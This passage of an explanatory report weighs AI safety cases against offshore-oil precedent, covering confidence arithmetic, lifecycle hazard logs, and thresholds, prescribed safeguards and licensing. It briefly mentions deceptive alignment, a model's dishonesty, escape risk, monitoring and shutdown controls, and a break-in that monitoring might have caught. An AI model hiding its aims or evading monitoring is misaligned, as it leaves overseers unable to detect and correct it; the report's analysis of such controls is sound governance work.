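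The principle is useful for deciding whether to add another safeguard. A developer would struggle to justify skipping a monitor that uses 1 percent of its computing budget and halves the risk of an escape. But a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release, so the principle has to be combined with the upper limit on risk described earlier. A developer that profits from the release shouldn't set that limit alone.

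### Can probabilities on claims be combined?

A decision-maker also needs to know how much confidence to place in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If about one in 20 forecasts of a sunny day turns out to be wrong, a forecaster may be 95 percent confident when predicting one. Similarly, a developer might claim that a model poses a very low risk, and a reviewer might be 95 percent confident that the argument supports this claim.

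They tested Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, on a small part of the cyber template. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on three other claims: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five days, and they would shut the model down within another day. With the side-claims that connect the evidence to the conclusion, the argument had seven parts.

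Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine the reviewer's confidence in each part. One multiplies the probabilities, as in the earlier example of ten independent claims. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent, which gives a minimum for overall confidence that holds even if the doubts are related.

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding the doubts |
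|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 0% |
| 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
| 99.3% | 95% | at least 95% |

To be 95 percent confident in the claim, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each of its seven parts. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and these parts are only a fragment of one branch of a safety case. Even 95 percent confidence would be far too low when the risk is a disaster that could kill thousands of people.

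The calculation can also be misleading. The same team and budget might support monitoring, revisions and shutdowns, so one budget cut could weaken all three, and multiplying their probabilities wouldn't show this. A more thorough safety case may get a lower score, because every added claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by hand, but a company could use the corrections to get the approval it wants.

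Someone also has to estimate the individual probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, with AI models playing the experts. They argue that others could repeat the process and inspect the reasoning more easily than with a human panel. That would be an improvement, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong. AI models may share the same blind spots, and a developer certainly shouldn't rely on a model's estimate of its own safety.

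Developers can gain confidence by supporting the same claim with more than one argument. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. Barrett and colleagues note that this kind of structure might produce better results than their example, in which every part had to be true.

Strigini (2025), in slides for an engineering workshop, explains the value of "backup claims", which are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one failed. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 10 million. If it knows nothing about the risk when that claim is wrong, the total yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 100. If it can also show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the claim is wrong, the total is at most about 1 in a million. That is about ten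 times the developer's original figure, but far below 1 in 100.

Adding up the probabilities is therefore most useful for finding the weakest parts of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying improved the argument. They suggest developers use the estimates, along with the likely effort of investigating each defeater, to choose which to investigate first. A reviewer could reasonably reject a safety case because its overall confidence was only 20 percent, but a score of 99 percent would be much weaker grounds for approval because it could depend on optimistic guesses.

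### Have AI safety cases drifted from the originals?

Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism. People want safety cases for AI because other dangerous industries use them, but if AI researchers borrow the name without the methods, experience in those industries is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the release of a finished model, whereas safety engineers keep working on theirs until the system goes out of service. They think the separate cases that some AI researchers have proposed for different stages, such as pre-training, make it harder to see how early decisions affect later risks. They also think a company's safety culture matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand, and they disagree with the suggestion that it is relevant mainly for weaker models.

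They propose a risk assessment that covers a model's whole life:

1. Identify the hazards and record them in a hazard log, which shows what staff still have to deal with.
2. Remove each hazard if possible.
3. Reduce the likelihood or severity of the hazards that remain.
4. Have a named person accept the residual risk or pay for more work.
5. Use the results in the safety case, and repeat the process as the system changes.

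For weapons, a developer might start by looking for dangerous information in the training data. It couldn't remove all of it, so it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer would then teach the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues also drew an example of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that an AI system doesn't lead to a catastrophic impact. One branch covers weapons, and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims and appears to share its developer's. In each branch, the developer gives evidence about its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

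They are right that a safety case should start before training, since a developer can't filter a model's training data afterwards. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs are a step in the direction they want. But starting early is hard even in industries with more experience. By March 1995, HSE had received 13 design-stage safety cases for new offshore installations, and some arrived too late for HSE to have much influence on the project.

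Better methods also can't replace missing evidence. A developer can list deceptive alignment in a hazard log, but nobody can yet show reliably that a safeguard against it works in a very capable model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI. Their proposal would make a developer's decisions more careful and easier to check, but it wouldn't solve the hardest technical problems.

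They also object to turning successful safety arguments into fixed rules, because safety cases are supposed to be flexible, but they want industry standards like those for cars. Both are possible if the standard sets how much assurance a developer needs for each level of risk and lets the developer choose its own safety argument.

### Did safety cases reduce accidents in other industries?

Researchers have little evidence on this. HSE studied 13 offshore installations and estimated that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. These were estimates from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of actual deaths, and some managers questioned how far to rely on such figures. HSE also thought that other laws, new technology and the industry's own response to the Piper Alpha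 disaster had probably contributed.

A thesis by Ali on drilling rigs was less encouraging. It compared incidents before and after six rigs got safety cases, using a control group, and found no reduction in the risk of major accidents or other incidents. However, no regulator required the safety cases, and staff made little use of them. Major accidents are also so rare that a study of six rigs could easily miss a real benefit.

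Sujan et al. (2016) review several industries and cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool. Among the critics they cite is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A reviewer for the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, replied that published data from the North Sea don't support her criticism. He also thought her paper gave too much attention to the Nimrod. But the North Sea data are also hard to interpret, because safety cases weren't the only change after Piper Alpha.

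There is better evidence that a regulator can use safety cases to get companies to make changes. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before it would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. In response, companies installed new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE suspected that expecting questions had affected companies at least as much as the questions themselves, because companies worked more carefully when they knew someone would check their work.

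Safety cases may therefore work best when a regulator can reject them. The difference between HSE's results and Ali's fits this explanation, but two such different studies can't prove it. In HSE's survey, 72 percent of offshore workers said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. This is encouraging, but people were also confident in the Nimrod, so confidence alone doesn't show that the risks are under control.

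### Other ways to decide

A developer or government could base the decision on something simpler than a safety case. Each option has advantages, as some events in 2026 show.

| Basis for the decision | What it handles best | Main weakness | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Fast, predictable decisions about known dangers | Doesn't show whether safeguards are good enough | GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty didn't clearly cross any threshold |
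| Prescribed safeguards | Known problems with known solutions | Rules can become outdated or miss new dangers | Monitoring every run that used tools would probably have exposed the Hugging Face break-in early |
| Licence from a regulator | Commercial pressure on the developer | The regulator needs expertise, time and a clear standard | The US government suspended Claude Fable 5, but without using a published AI safety standard |
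| Safety case | New systems and combinations of safeguards | A persuasive argument can hide weak evidence | METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate |

A fixed threshold is enough for many models. If a model is far from being able to help with a weapon, the developer doesn't need a long argument about classifiers. A precisely defined threshold is also harder to evade through argument than a safety case.

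Prescribed safeguards are better when everyone already knows what to do. For example, a rule that every run using tools must have working monitoring would be easy to understand and check. But inspectors can enforce a checklist without noticing a much larger danger, as they did on oil platforms before Piper Alpha.

Under a licensing system, the regulator makes the decision but still needs a basis for it, such as a test score, a list of safeguards or a safety case. Britain's offshore rules, for instance, made an accepted safety case a kind of licence. *Regulatory approaches*, a comparison of national systems, finds that safety case rules and the American mix of prescriptive and performance-based rules cover many of the same subjects. They differ more in how companies document their work and how regulators review it.

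AI regulators could combine these methods too. They could use a capability threshold to identify the models that need close attention, then require a short list of controls plus a safety case for those models. A developer couldn't use a good argument to make up for a missing control, so it would have less to gain from clever writing. However, a developer with a better but unusual safeguard might have to wait for permission to use it.

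When reviewers can't tell whether a model is safe, the normal rule for safety cases is not to go ahead. But if only one company follows this rule, it could fall months behind a less careful competitor. A regulator could apply the rule to every company, which would put a developer that is honest about its doubts at much less of a disadvantage.
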